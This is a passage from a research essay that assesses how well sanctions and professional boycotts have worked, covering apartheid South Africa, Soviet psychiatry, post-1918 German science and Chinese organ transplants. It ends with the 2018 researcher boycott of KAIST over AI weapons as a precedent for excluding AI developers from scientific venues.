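In *Sanctions on South Africa*, the economist Philip Levy (1999) concludes that the economic sanctions of the mid-1980s probably played a very small role in ending apartheid, mainly because they did limited economic damage and the political change came long afterward. He attributes the change partly to the collapse of the communist bloc. He accepts that sanctions cannot be ruled out as a cause, because they preceded the change, but he thinks their main effect was probably psychological. He also warns against using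 South Africa as the lone major example of sanctions that worked.

The trade record supports him. *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*, a Federal Reserve paper by Coulibaly, finds that South Africa's exports and imports both kept growing between 1985 and 1993. The bans had many loopholes. The United States admitted tuna shipped from South Africa if foreign fishermen had caught it in international waters, and lobster tails from South African waters if a foreign vessel had processed them. Coal exports grew in the late 1980s even though the sanctions targeted coal.

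Evidence from share prices is similar. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return predicted from the wider market's movement. If investors think the news will cost a company money, its shares should do worse than predicted. They examined announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and voluntary withdrawals from South Africa, and found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attribute this to how little business the companies did there. They also found weak evidence that institutional investors increased their holdings in companies that withdrew.

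This is good evidence that selling shares in protest did not hurt South Africa through the stock market, but weaker evidence about sanctions as a whole. Prices respond to surprises, and after years of campaigning, investors may have already expected a new state law or a company's departure. From 1985 South Africa also made foreign investors move their money through a separate currency, the financial rand, which traded at a discount, so a rush to leave may have shown up partly in that discount and not in Johannesburg share prices. Most importantly, the country's worst financial trouble came from its loans.

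Foreigners had grown wary of owning factories and shares in South Africa, so the country had come to rely on borrowing. By 1985 loans made up more than 60 percent of its foreign liabilities, and 70 percent of that lending was due within a year. In mid-1985 Chase Manhattan, a New York bank, said it would not renew its loans as they came due, and other banks followed. In September the government stopped repaying the principal on $13.6 billion of debt, about 60 percent of the total. It reached a longer-term agreement with the banks in March 1987, but for only three years.

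Chase had behaved differently a generation earlier. Davis (1993), in *Squeezing Apartheid*, recalls that after the Sharpeville massacre of 1960, when police shot dead 69 black protesters, the bank led a group of ten banks that lent South Africa $40 million to make up for the capital leaving the country. Davis, who had campaigned for sanctions since 1966, credits the sanctions movement with part of the change. By the 1980s American churches, universities and cities were withdrawing money from banks that lent to South Africa. But the banks also had a financial reason to leave, since they were making short-term loans to a country in revolt. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, says foreign companies in general left because of both the risk to their reputations and the worsening investment climate. If fear of losing money would have driven the banks out anyway, the revolt deserves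 the credit. Much of the disagreement over sanctions is about whether to count the banks' withdrawal as a sanction.

Coulibaly finds that the financial squeeze did serious damage. Net capital inflows averaged 2.2 percent of GDP between 1970 and 1985, but from 1985 to 1993 capital flowed out every year, at an average of about 2 percent of GDP. Growth in output per worker fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1976–84 to 0.8 percent, and investment shrank by 2.6 percent a year. Over the period, output per worker averaged 9.5 percent below its earlier trend.

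Sanctions can explain only part of that gap. Coulibaly's model of an economy that suddenly loses access to foreign credit produces, under his standard assumptions, a shortfall of about 3.5 percent, little more than a third of the one in the data. Capital had also left the country between 1977 and 1980, and the 1979 outflow was larger, relative to GDP, than in any year of the embargo. Coulibaly considers and rejects several other causes, including political instability, but he does not discuss the price of gold. Gold often brought in 40 to 50 percent of South Africa's foreign earnings, and by Davis's figures its price fell from an average of $613 an ounce in 1980 to about $350. *Policy change and economic growth*, from the research body ERSA, attributes the slow growth before 1994 to a combination of sanctions, political instability and the government's own economic policy.

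De Klerk's estimate of 1.5 percent a year looks high next to these figures. It is about equal to the entire slowdown Coulibaly measured, so de Klerk was in effect blaming sanctions for all of it. Estimates of the money lost also vary widely. The International Monetary Fund put the foreign investment South Africa missed between 1985 and 1991 at $8 billion, or 3 percent of GDP over the period. Davis cites a bankers' study that put the total cost, including lost exports, at $32 billion to $40 billion for 1985–89 alone.

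Levy's point about the long delay applies less to the loss of loans than to trade bans. The damage from lost investment builds up slowly, and under the 1987 agreement the government had to deal with its creditors again by 1990. But a government can put up with heavy costs for a long time. South Africa's government kept apartheid even though, as President P. W. Botha told parliament in 1986, getting around an oil embargo had added 22 billion rand to the country's oil bill between 1973 and 1984.

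The arms embargo is the pressure most likely to have changed a policy directly. Davis reports that South Africa paid up to double the normal price for weapons on the black market and still flew outdated aircraft. By 1986–87 its air force was struggling against Angola's Soviet-supplied fighters, and Hamill says this led South Africa to rethink its policy, leave Angola and accept Namibia's independence. But the government could do both without ending white rule at home.

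### What white South Africans believed

The Institute's surveys, sent every two years to a panel of white households, show whether white South Africans felt under pressure. The results published in 1986 came from December 1985, when many townships were in revolt.

| Share of white respondents who | Dec. 1985 | Jan. 1988 | Jan. 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that equal political rights for Blacks were the only way to avoid tougher sanctions in the long run | 54.3% | 41.5% | 55% |
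| did not think the economy was strong enough to keep sanctions from hurting | 71.0% | 51.6% | 68.8% |
| wanted to refuse minerals to countries that imposed sanctions | 56.8% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| wanted the government to negotiate directly with the ANC | 40.1% | 36.2% | 52.3% |

By January 1990, most whites thought that only equal rights would prevent tougher sanctions. Among English speakers 76.6 percent agreed, compared with only 40.8 percent of Afrikaans speakers, who were the National Party's core voters. But the Afrikaans figure had risen from 27.8 percent in 1988.

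These answers show that whites felt the pressure, but not that the pressure caused the reforms. The statement was about what it would take to avoid sanctions, and someone who agreed with it might still have preferred the sanctions. Many respondents clearly wanted to fight back, with 57.5 percent in favor of withholding minerals, a share that barely changed in four years. Since 55 percent accepted the link between rights and sanctions, at least one respondent in eight must have held both views.

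Belief in the power of sanctions also fell just after the toughest ones arrived. Congress passed its main sanctions law, the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, in October 1986, and by January 1988 fewer whites thought that sanctions would hurt or that equal rights were the way to avoid them. Du Pisani's report on the 1988 survey links the changed mood to the state of emergency, which had reduced the violence, and to the government's control of the news. Whites seem to have judged foreign pressure partly by how calm things looked at home. In 1990, support for talks with the ANC was 12 points above its 1985 level, while belief that equal rights were the way to avoid sanctions had only recovered from its fall. So something besides fear of sanctions was probably making whites readier to negotiate.

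### What isolation added

Klotz argues that both supporters and critics of sanctions have paid too little attention to the norm of racial equality, which gave outsiders their reason to act and affected how South Africa responded. She and Neta Crawford later edited *How Sanctions Work* (1999), which examines the effects of sanctions in several areas besides trade. Their approach helps show how isolation could have affected South Africa even where it cost the country little money.

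Public disapproval had its clearest effect on companies abroad. General Electric dropped a $138 million joint venture with a South African mining company in 1982 and admitted that public pressure in Connecticut, where it was based, had influenced the decision. Executives began to talk about the "hassle factor". Teoh and colleagues found that South Africa mattered little to these companies, which helps to explain why the pressure worked. Their profits there were small, and campaigners could make those profits more trouble than they were worth. Disapproval helped to produce the economic loss in these cases, so the two can't be fully separated. Davis concedes that some withdrawals were less complete than they looked, because many companies went on selling through licences and local distributors.

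Isolation also gave the ANC, the government's main opponent, the international standing that the government was losing. By 1989 the ANC had at least as many offices abroad as South Africa had embassies, according to Hamill, and the UN had given the liberation movements official status and substantial funds. Even the Reagan and Thatcher governments had begun talking to the ANC by 1987. When de Klerk decided to negotiate, foreign governments already regarded the ANC as necessary to any settlement.

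The terms for ending the isolation were fairly clear as well. The 1986 American law called on South Africa to lift the state of emergency, release political prisoners, allow free political expression, set a timetable for ending apartheid laws and negotiate with representatives of all groups. De Klerk's announcements matched this list so closely that Hamill does not think it was a coincidence. The match is weaker evidence than he suggests, since the ANC wanted most of the same things and any serious offer of talks would have had to include them. Still, the list made it easy for foreigners to reward de Klerk. Britain eased its sanctions almost as soon as Mandela was free, and the United States lifted its own in July 1991, the day after the Olympic committee ended its ban.

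Most white South Africans do not seem to have seen their country as completely isolated. In January 1990, 88 percent of them thought that Margaret Thatcher was favourably disposed towards South Africa, and 73 percent thought the same of President George Bush. De Klerk later said that without his reforms the country "would soon have been completely isolated", which suggests that he feared future isolation more than the isolation South Africa had already experienced. But he also mentioned the collapse of trade and worsening violence, so even his own account does not single out the loss of international acceptance.

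South Africa in the early 1970s is the closest thing to a test of isolation by itself. The Olympic movement had expelled it, and campaigners had stopped its cricket tour of England. Foreign money was still coming in, however, and by Davis's figures it paid for almost a quarter of the country's investment in 1975–76. The government responded with "multinational" sport and left the rest of apartheid alone. It did not yet face a sustained revolt either, so we can't tell from this period whether the revolt or the loss of credit made the difference later. But white South Africa was shut out of much of world sport for years without its government offering to share power.

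## What happened when scientists and doctors were excluded

Campaigners also tried to isolate South Africa's universities. The academic boycott was never as complete as the sports boycott, but it is closer to how AI developers could be isolated, because it cut academics off from conferences, journals and colleagues. Scientists and doctors have used the same method against German scientists, Soviet psychiatrists and Chinese transplant surgeons. Their demands ranged from the release of named patients to a whole nation's return to civilised conduct.

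### The academic boycott of South Africa

The United Nations called for limits on cultural contact with South Africa from 1962, and black academics there and a minority of their white colleagues asked for an international boycott of the universities. Georgiou, in *Universities, Solidarity, and International Boycotts*, says that academics abroad observed the boycott only patchily until the late 1980s. In 1980 the UN asked for a partial academic boycott that would isolate supporters of apartheid in the universities and help its opponents. The European Community and the Commonwealth passed similar resolutions in 1985.

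According to Lancaster and Haricombe's *The Academic Boycott of South Africa*, the boycott took at least eight forms. Foreign scholars refused to visit South Africa, to invite or collaborate with its academics, or to examine their students' theses. Journals turned down South African manuscripts, and some publishers would not sell books or software there. Conference organisers barred South Africans, and some universities denied them access or refused to recognise their degrees. Japan, India, Finland and the Soviet Union routinely denied South Africans visas. Trinity College Dublin went further than most and threatened its own staff with censure or dismissal if they collaborated with South Africans.

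The refusal to supply books was especially controversial. The American sanctions law of 1986 exempted scholarly materials, but Denmark banned them, and several American publishers imposed their own embargo. University Microfilms International stopped supplying copies of dissertations to South Africa. One South African librarian said that it had become easier to get materials from the Soviet Union than from the United States. Some foreign libraries returned requests for photocopies with anti-apartheid slogans scribbled on them. Opponents of the boycott argued that withholding medical research could harm the health of the people it was supposed to help.

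The best-known exclusion was of South African and Namibian delegates from an archaeology congress planned for Southampton, England, in September 1986. In late 1985 the Labour-run city council said it would withhold its promised funding unless the organisers kept them out. The archaeologist Joan Gero wrote in a 1999 paper that the local organisers agreed partly because the congress would otherwise have collapsed financially, and partly because they thought the ban was right. The international union of archaeologists that had planned the event disowned it. All but a few North American archaeologists withdrew, as did the whole Israeli delegation, while much support came from Eastern Europe, Africa, India and South America. The organisers held the meeting anyway, as the World Archaeological Congress, and used the fees of those who had withdrawn to pay for people who could not otherwise afford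 to come. The congress became a permanent rival to the old union.

The ban applied to people regardless of their beliefs. Some of those who stayed away had worked in South Africa and knew that their barred colleagues were among the most active opponents of apartheid. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ban against South African scientists threatens academic freedom* objected that the ban covered anyone working at a South African university, whatever their nationality. The Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien thought it ludicrous to expect any effect on the government, because the Afrikaner right despised intellectuals and saw the universities as nests of traitors.

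The congress's organiser, Peter Ucko, disagreed. In *Moral?*, a Times Higher Education article by Caroline Davis (2002), he said Desmond Tutu and Nelson Mandela had told him that the boycott played a major role in the fall of apartheid. He also said it had caused "huge disarray in government circles". This is weak evidence, since Ucko was defending his own decision and reporting what two leaders had said to a supporter.

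Some campaigners wanted a selective boycott that would spare apartheid's opponents, but it was difficult to decide who qualified. Cobber's *A Flexible Approach*, written in late 1986, describes how a sociology congress in New Delhi admitted two South Africans that August without telling them why they were acceptable and others were not. In October a conference at York on the South African economy after apartheid vetted none of its delegates. The president of the Anti-Apartheid Movement spoke at its dinner in favour of the academic boycott, apparently unaware that his audience was the largest gathering of South African academics in Britain for many years.

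Cobber proposed that a joint committee of political organisations and academic bodies inside South Africa should do the vetting, because foreign organisers knew too little about individuals. He admitted that the political organisations might not have the time, and that no suitable academic body existed. An association of anti-apartheid university staff formed in 1988 and campaigned with the ANC for a selective boycott. Opponents of boycotts still objected to judging scholars by their politics, and supporters of a total boycott thought selection impractical.

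### An irritation more than an obstacle

To measure the boycott's effects, Lorraine Haricombe and F. W. Lancaster posted 900 questionnaires in 1990–91 to a random sample of academics at 21 South African universities, divided equally among the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. They got 513 back, or 57 percent. About 57 percent of those who replied also reported some effect from the boycott.

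| Effect reported | Respondents | Share of 513 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign scholars refused to visit | 155 | 30% |
| Difficulty getting books, journals or other information | 153 | 30% |
| Barred from a conference abroad | 76 | 15% |
| Problems collaborating with foreign scholars | 48 | 9% |
| Manuscript refused by a foreign publisher | 31 | 6% |

They concluded that the boycott was "more of an irritation than a true obstacle" to research. People who needed a book or a paper could usually get it through third parties in friendlier countries, though it took longer and cost more. Musiker, a former university librarian in Johannesburg who reviewed their book in 1996, notes that British libraries kept lending to South Africa throughout. He adds that the fall of the rand, which he attributes to economic sanctions, harmed library budgets more than the academic boycott.

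Stellenbosch University, a rich institution, adapted well to the boycott. Stefanie Baumert and Jan Botha, whose study Georgiou summarises, interviewed academics who had worked there at the time. They remembered the boycott as isolating, but when asked further, they described continuing foreign collaboration. The university had increased its funding for research trips abroad and for visiting academics. Its small share of foreign students grew, although fewer came from Western Europe after 1985.

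Lancaster and Haricombe point out that the survey may understate the effects because some scholars stopped applying to foreign conferences or submitting to certain journals, and so were never refused. Academics also could not always tell why a journal had rejected them. Some suspected politics behind ordinary rejections, and a few wondered whether suppliers were deliberately sending them inactive antibodies. But the survey could also overstate the effects if people with a grievance were more likely to respond. If none of the 387 people who did not reply had felt any effect, the share affected would fall from 57 percent to about a third.

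Academics at the English-language universities reported effects of the boycott most often, followed by those at the Afrikaans universities and then those at the mostly black ones. The English-language universities had the most contacts to lose. Baumert and Botha's interviewees said Stellenbosch, which taught mainly in Afrikaans, was already insular before the boycott began. In *Mandela's death triggers memories of anti-apartheid struggle* (Times Higher Education, 2013), Chris Brink, who became head of mathematics at the University of Cape Town after Mandela's release, said this insularity suited the government to some extent.

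So the loss fell more heavily on the English-language universities, which had the stronger reputation for opposing apartheid, than on the Afrikaans ones, which were closer to the government. That reputation was partly undeserved, since Cobber thought active opponents were a small minority even there. But the boycott still largely missed policymakers, who were more interested in rugby than in scholarship. Brink and Mary Stuart, another vice-chancellor who had lived under apartheid, both thought the sports boycott had more impact.

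Many South African scholars told Lancaster and Haricombe that isolation had made their departments more quarrelsome. But academics who couldn't easily get foreign textbooks wrote their own, which were better suited to local conditions. Isolation also left gaps in scholars' knowledge that mattered after apartheid. The educationist Neville Alexander complained in 1995 that his colleagues knew almost nothing about how Australia, Belgium and Canada taught children in several languages.

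Georgiou suggests that the boycott might still have hurt the government. The universities worked closely with the state and industry, so weaker research could have added to the country's economic troubles. This is possible, but the survey gives it little support. Scientists were more likely than other academics to call the effects severe, but few in any field thought the boycott had seriously held back their work.

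### Soviet psychiatry

From the late 1960s the KGB and Soviet prosecutors increasingly sent dissidents to psychiatric hospitals instead of prison camps. *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR*, a 1990 Human Rights Watch report, describes the usual procedure. Police arrested someone on a political charge, and psychiatrists, usually at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, declared him insane. A court then tried him in his absence and sent him to a police-run hospital for an indefinite term. The main diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", supposedly a latent form of the illness. Some psychiatrists counted "excessive valuation of the West" among its symptoms.

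The national societies that made up the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), led by the British and the Americans, did the excluding. At its 1977 congress in Honolulu, the WPA adopted the first international code of ethics for psychiatrists, which *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* traces to the Soviet cases. It also narrowly passed a resolution that condemned the political abuse of psychiatry and named the Soviet Union. Soviet officials were already worried. In an internal report from 1976, reproduced in Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017), they tracked the campaign closely, down to the 56 scientists on a committee in Geneva, and blamed "pro-Zionist elements" for influencing the British.

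The Western societies gave the Soviet psychiatric society lists of patients they believed were sane and asked it to justify their detention. It gave superficial answers. *Athens and beyond* (1989), an account in a British psychiatric journal, says the World Psychiatric Association would almost certainly have expelled the Soviets at its next congress, in Vienna in 1983. The Soviet society resigned in January 1983, complaining of slander. At the congress, the British proposed making its return conditional on "sincere co-operation" and concrete evidence that the abuse was easing.

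Not much changed for the next three years. For many years before 1986, human rights groups had known of 200 to 300 political prisoners in psychiatric detention. The government then quietly released about 70 in 1986–87 and another 30 to 40 in 1988–89. It also passed a law on psychiatric treatment in 1988, but Human Rights Watch found it weak and largely unenforced.

Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms are the obvious rival explanation. After coming to power in 1985, he allowed much freer public criticism, and Soviet newspapers began to expose the hospitals. The Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted a better human rights record because political prisoners had become an obstacle in its negotiations with the West, including a major review conference in Vienna. Most Soviet psychiatric leaders were not seeking forgiveness. In January 1988 Georgy Morozov, the head of the Serbsky Institute, said they would not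 apply to rejoin unless the WPA changed its voting system, and the Health Ministry wanted an apology first.

The Foreign Ministry disagreed and allowed American psychiatrists to inspect the system in February and March 1989. They found no mental disorder in six of the 15 hospitalized patients they examined. The hospital released one of the six the day after the visit ended. The other five stayed locked up for months, until the authorities freed four of them that October, at the time of the WPA's congress in Athens, which was due to vote on Soviet membership. Gorbachev's reforms explain why the Soviet Union was willing to free dissidents, but the congress probably explains why it freed these four that month.

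At Athens, Western delegates negotiated with Yury Reshetov, a Foreign Ministry official who was in effect running the Soviet delegation. He first said only that abuses "could have taken place". When the delegates told him this was not enough for readmission, he agreed to a statement that psychiatric abuse had occurred "for non-medical, including political, reasons". The Soviet society also withdrew its accusation of slander. The congress readmitted it by 291 votes to 45, on condition that it accept an inspection within a year. If the inspectors found continuing abuse, the WPA would meet to consider suspending the society. The congress also admitted a small independent Russian association without conditions, although the Soviet authorities had refused its members visas.

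These terms were softer than many Western psychiatrists had wanted. The American Psychiatric Association had asked for accountability for past abuse, but the men who had run the system kept their posts. The WPA's leaders had wanted the Soviets back. *Psychiatry Group May Readmit Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that the executive committee voted 4 to 0 for provisional readmission that spring, before the American inspectors published their findings. After Athens, most Soviet newspapers left out the conditions, and a Soviet delegate asked the WPA to reword its resolution to say that abuse "may have occurred", which the WPA refused to do. Human Rights Watch feared that readmission had largely removed the incentive to reform.

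The exclusion therefore led to an admission, an inspection and probably some releases, but it did not change who ran Soviet psychiatry. The profession's disapproval did not last either. In 2021 the WPA publicly congratulated the Russian psychiatrist Anatoly Smulevich on his 90th birthday and praised his long contribution to psychiatry. Smulevich had been one of the main researchers of sluggish schizophrenia, as van Voren (2021) complains in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*.

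### German science after the First World War

In October 1914, ninety-three German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium, including the killing of civilians and the destruction of Leuven and its university library. Just before the war ended, Allied scientists announced that they could not resume personal relations with their enemies until the Central Powers could rejoin "the concert of civilized nations". They then founded the International Research Council, which shut German, Austrian, Hungarian and Bulgarian scientists out of the main international associations and meetings.

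No scientist could tell from this what he had to do to be readmitted, or how anyone would judge whether he had done it. The demand may also have been partly a cover for rivalry. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013) says that the Allied academies wanted to stop German scientists, publications and the German language from regaining their dominance in international science. If so, better behaviour would not have helped the Germans much, because the Allies would have gained from excluding them however they behaved.

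The exclusion of German scientists was strict at first and then loosened. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, cite a 1940 count of the international conferences that banned Germans: all of them in 1919, about 85 percent in 1920, about 60 percent in 1921 and 1922, and about half in 1924 and 1925. No German mathematicians attended the international congresses of 1920 and 1924, but 106 went in 1928. Organisers of the Solvay conferences, small meetings of leading physicists, made an exception for Albert Einstein, but he turned down the 1924 invitation because they had invited none of his German colleagues.

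In 1922, scientists from neutral countries proposed inviting the Central Powers to join the council, but the Allied majority refused. The council invited them in June 1926, and the German academies declined. Germany had signed the Locarno treaties with its former enemies a few months earlier, so the boycott probably ended because politics had improved and many scientists were tired of it. There is little sign that the boycott changed anyone's conduct.

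Excluding scientists did a lot of harm to science. Iaria and colleagues used university directories to identify scientists around the world and collected their papers from 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. After 1914, scientists on each side largely stopped citing recent work from the other. The share of their references going to that work fell by about 85 percent relative to references to work from home. They cited the other side's older work as before, which suggests that they were unaware of the new research rather than snubbing it. Stamps in Harvard's library support this. Before the war, a German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. It took around 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s.

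They then asked whether the loss of contact reduced output by comparing fields that had relied heavily on top research from the enemy camp before the war with fields that had not. In the United States, 32 percent of biochemists' citations to top research went to work from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 percent for biologists. After 1914, American biochemists fell behind American biologists, publishing about a third fewer papers a year by comparison. Across all fields, a scientist whose field had drawn an extra 10 percent of its citations from the enemy camp's very best work, rather than from the best work at home, published about 0.17 standard deviations fewer papers a year. The results held when the economists accounted for war deaths and fighting on home territory, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

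This is strong evidence that cutting scientists off from one another harms research, but weaker evidence about the effect of the boycott itself. The main estimates of output treat every year after 1914 alike, so they combine the effects of the war, the boycott and the years that followed. The citation figures separate these periods. The gap was slightly wider during the boycott than during the war, but this may be partly because the war had already broken contacts between scientists.

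The boycott also harmed both sides, including the American biochemists, who belonged to the side that imposed it. Allied scientists' own work suffered, and they gained little from the boycott because the people it hurt had no clear way to end it.

### Organs from executed prisoners

For decades Chinese hospitals took most of their transplant organs from executed prisoners. Allison, Caplan and colleagues (2015) report in *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* that China transplanted about 120,000 organs between 1977 and 2009 but recorded only 130 voluntary donations from people who had died. Officials denied using prisoners until late 2005, when the vice-minister of health, Huang Jiefu, admitted that up to 95 percent of transplanted organs came from executions. Witnesses have also alleged that hospitals killed detained members of Falun Gong,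 a banned spiritual movement, for their organs. Chinese officials deny this.

The Transplantation Society, the main international body in the field, responded by barring doctors who took part in the practice from its membership, from speaking at international congresses and from publishing in the medical literature. Some leading journals refused Chinese authors' papers. The society demanded only that doctors stop using organs from executed prisoners, even those who had signed a consent form, because nobody awaiting execution can consent freely. It exempted Huang, for reasons Allison and colleagues could not establish. He later said he was its only remaining member from mainland China.

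China changed its rules several times after that. A 2007 law banned the sale of organs and required written consent, and the health ministry cut the number of hospitals allowed to do transplants from more than 600 to 164. In 2010 officials started a voluntary donation programme, which became a national system in 2013. But China repeatedly broke promises to stop using prisoners' organs. The Chinese Medical Association made one in 2007, the year before the Beijing Olympics. In November 2013, 38 hospitals promised to stop immediately, but four months later Huang announced a plan to bring prisoners' organs into the new voluntary system.

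In December 2014 Huang announced that from 1 January 2015 China would use only organs donated voluntarily by citizens. Many foreign newspapers reported that China would stop using prisoners' organs, but that same week China Daily quoted him as saying that prisoners could still donate. He had already explained that once a willing prisoner's organs entered the national system, they counted as a citizen's donation. Allison and colleagues call this a semantic trick. It met the wording of the demand but evaded its purpose. After criticism from abroad, Huang told The New York Times in November 2015 that he had been speaking only "philosophically".

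Those who had imposed the exclusion largely accepted this. The Transplantation Society invited Huang to lecture at its 2016 congress in Hong Kong. Chinese media reported in 2017 that the society, the World Health Organization and two other bodies had called China's system "ethically proper". Robertson, Hinde and Lavee (2019) object in *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data* that these bodies had relied on pre-arranged visits to a few transplant centres and had not tried to verify what officials told them.

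Robertson and colleagues tested China's official figures, which rose from 34 voluntary deceased donors in 2010 to 6,316 in 2018. The national figures almost exactly matched a quadratic curve defined by a single number. Donations depend on thousands of separate deaths and family decisions, so they should rise unevenly. When they compared the fit with data from 50 other countries, the Chinese figures stood out. The researchers also found contradictory or implausible numbers in the records of five provinces. They concluded that officials had systematically falsified the data and misclassified some nonvoluntary organs as voluntary.

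Yearly government targets might produce smoother growth, but they would not explain the contradictions between records. Robertson and colleagues accept that real voluntary donation also occurred, often with large cash payments to families. Their analysis shows that the published data are poor evidence of reform, but it cannot show how many organs still came from prisoners.

Robertson and colleagues themselves name bad publicity abroad as a main reason for the reform. *Nobel Peace Prize nomination for Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting (DAFOH)*, written in support of a campaign group, credits both the embargo and dialogue. Huang, however, said that the domestic and international environment had made the 2014 announcement possible, "especially the climate of anti-corruption". The illicit organ trade was an obvious target for the large campaign President Xi Jinping was then running against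 corruption. The health ministry also had its own reasons to control a business in which hundreds of hospitals had competed for bodies. The embargo probably strengthened officials like Huang who wanted a regular donation system, but nobody can say whether it reduced the use of prisoners.

### Narrow and general demands

Judging by these cases, narrow professional demands seem to work better than broad ones. The psychiatrists and transplant doctors asked their colleagues to stop a particular practice, and both campaigns got admissions, new rules and probably some change in the practice itself. The scientists who boycotted Germany asked for a change in the nation's character, and those who boycotted South Africa asked for the end of its political system, neither of which a professor could have delivered.

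But the campaigns with narrow demands had other advantages. They excluded people who were taking part in the abuse, since Soviet psychiatrists signed the diagnoses and Chinese surgeons transplanted the organs. Most South African archaeologists had nothing to do with running apartheid, and a narrow demand aimed at bystanders like them might have failed too. The Soviet and Chinese governments were also unusually interested in foreign approval at the time, the Soviets because they wanted better relations with the West and the Chinese partly because they were preparing to host the Olympics. The psychiatrists' demand was just as narrow in 1983, but the Soviet government then in power did not care about foreign approval, and the demand achieved almost nothing until that government changed.

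Offering a path to readmission helped most when the excluders could check for themselves that the excluded group had met their conditions. American psychiatrists could examine named patients in Moscow and judge whether they were ill. Transplant doctors couldn't tell from a surgeon's paper where a kidney came from, so they restored access based on promises. A company's internal safety tests are more like the transplant case. Even a well-designed path to readmission gives less leverage once the group is back in, and the World Psychiatric Association lost most of its influence over the Soviet society after readmitting it. The sports campaigners avoided that problem by repeatedly raising their demands, but this gave white officials less reason to make small concessions.

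Four cases cannot establish a general rule, and these four are not a fair sample. People remember the Soviet case because something happened in it, while a learned society that excluded foreign colleagues and achieved nothing would leave little trace. A better test would compare countries with the same abuse but different amounts of pressure from the profession. Romania might serve, since *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* mentions extensive reports of systematic abuse there in the 1980s, when the WPA was focused mainly on the Soviet Union. Until someone makes that comparison, the best evidence comes from timing within a single case, such as the Soviet authorities' release of four patients when the Athens congress met.

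## Excluding AI developers from scientific venues

In April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, until it gave assurances about a new weapons laboratory. Scientific bodies later excluded Huawei's engineers, in 2019, and researchers from a wider group of Chinese institutions, in 2026. In those two cases, the organisers were trying to comply with American sanctions and export law, not to enforce an AI safety norm. The cases are still useful because a conference enforcing a safety norm would exclude many of the same people and could expect some of the same reactions.

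### KAIST's weapons laboratory

In February 2018 KAIST and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a joint research centre on AI and national defence. Jun (2018) reported in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, published in The Korea Times, that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". KAIST was to supply 25 researchers. Hanwha hoped to finish four projects by the end of 2018: an AI command system, navigation software for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and an object-tracking technique.

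Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST about the centre in early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018). When he still had no answer on 4 April, he released an open letter. Its signatories came from 30 countries, though none worked in South Korea, and included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field. In the letter, reproduced in Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018), they pledged not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". UN talks on such weapons were due to resume in Geneva on 9 April.

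KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied within hours. He denied any intention to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", and promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh told reporters that KAIST had made "two significant concessions". But the Taipei Times (2018) reported that he also wondered how anyone could keep control of a submerged submarine that was out of contact. The signatories ended the boycott on 9 April, after Walsh had consulted them.

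KAIST can hardly have lost many visitors or projects in five days, so the penalty was almost entirely bad publicity. The university left a private inquiry unanswered for a month but answered a public one the same day, which is good evidence that the publicity produced the answer. In a Gulf News article, *It's not too late to save the world from killer robots*, Walsh called the boycott "an overnight success" that set a precedent.

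It is harder to say what the boycott changed. KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons, and if that was true, the boycott did not prevent any. The evidence that KAIST had intended to was weak. Jun's article used the phrase "search for and eliminate targets without human control" to define AI arms in general, not to describe the centre's work. The signatories' press release at the end of the boycott joined this definition to the article's description of the centre, which made KAIST appear to be developing those weapons. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) said that Korean media had linked the centre to "armed quadcopters", which Jun had listed only as an example of autonomous arms.

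KAIST also gave outsiders reason to be suspicious. It removed news of the opening ceremony from its website and began calling Hanwha Systems an "IT firm", although Hanwha's chief executive had talked at the opening about adding AI to existing "weapons systems". Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, adds that the university said during the boycott that it would continue its defence research and its work with Hanwha. The signatories could not see inside the laboratory and relied on the president's word when they restored contact.

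KAIST did make one small change soon afterwards. By June 2018 it had set up an ethics subcommittee on AI, according to Jun (2018), *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*, and it invited Walsh to speak at a public forum that month. But a KAIST group had been studying the ethics of AI since 2016, so the boycott was probably not the only cause.

KAIST's military work continued and later expanded. Hanwha Systems signed a new three-year AI research agreement with the university in August 2020, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In 2023 KAIST started work on small military drones with the defence ministry. It also opened an "Autonomy Hub" with another Hanwha company to develop self-driving military vehicles. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* says one of the hub's tasks is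 helping vehicles work out their position when an enemy jams radio signals. By July 2025 KAIST was running a research centre on military swarms, where the missile maker LIG Nex1 was helping with work on surveillance, reconnaissance and interception. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate* reports that the two were planning another centre, for autonomous defence systems. That month KAIST also joined a Hanwha Systems agreement on AI to help air-defence commanders choose which weapon to use.

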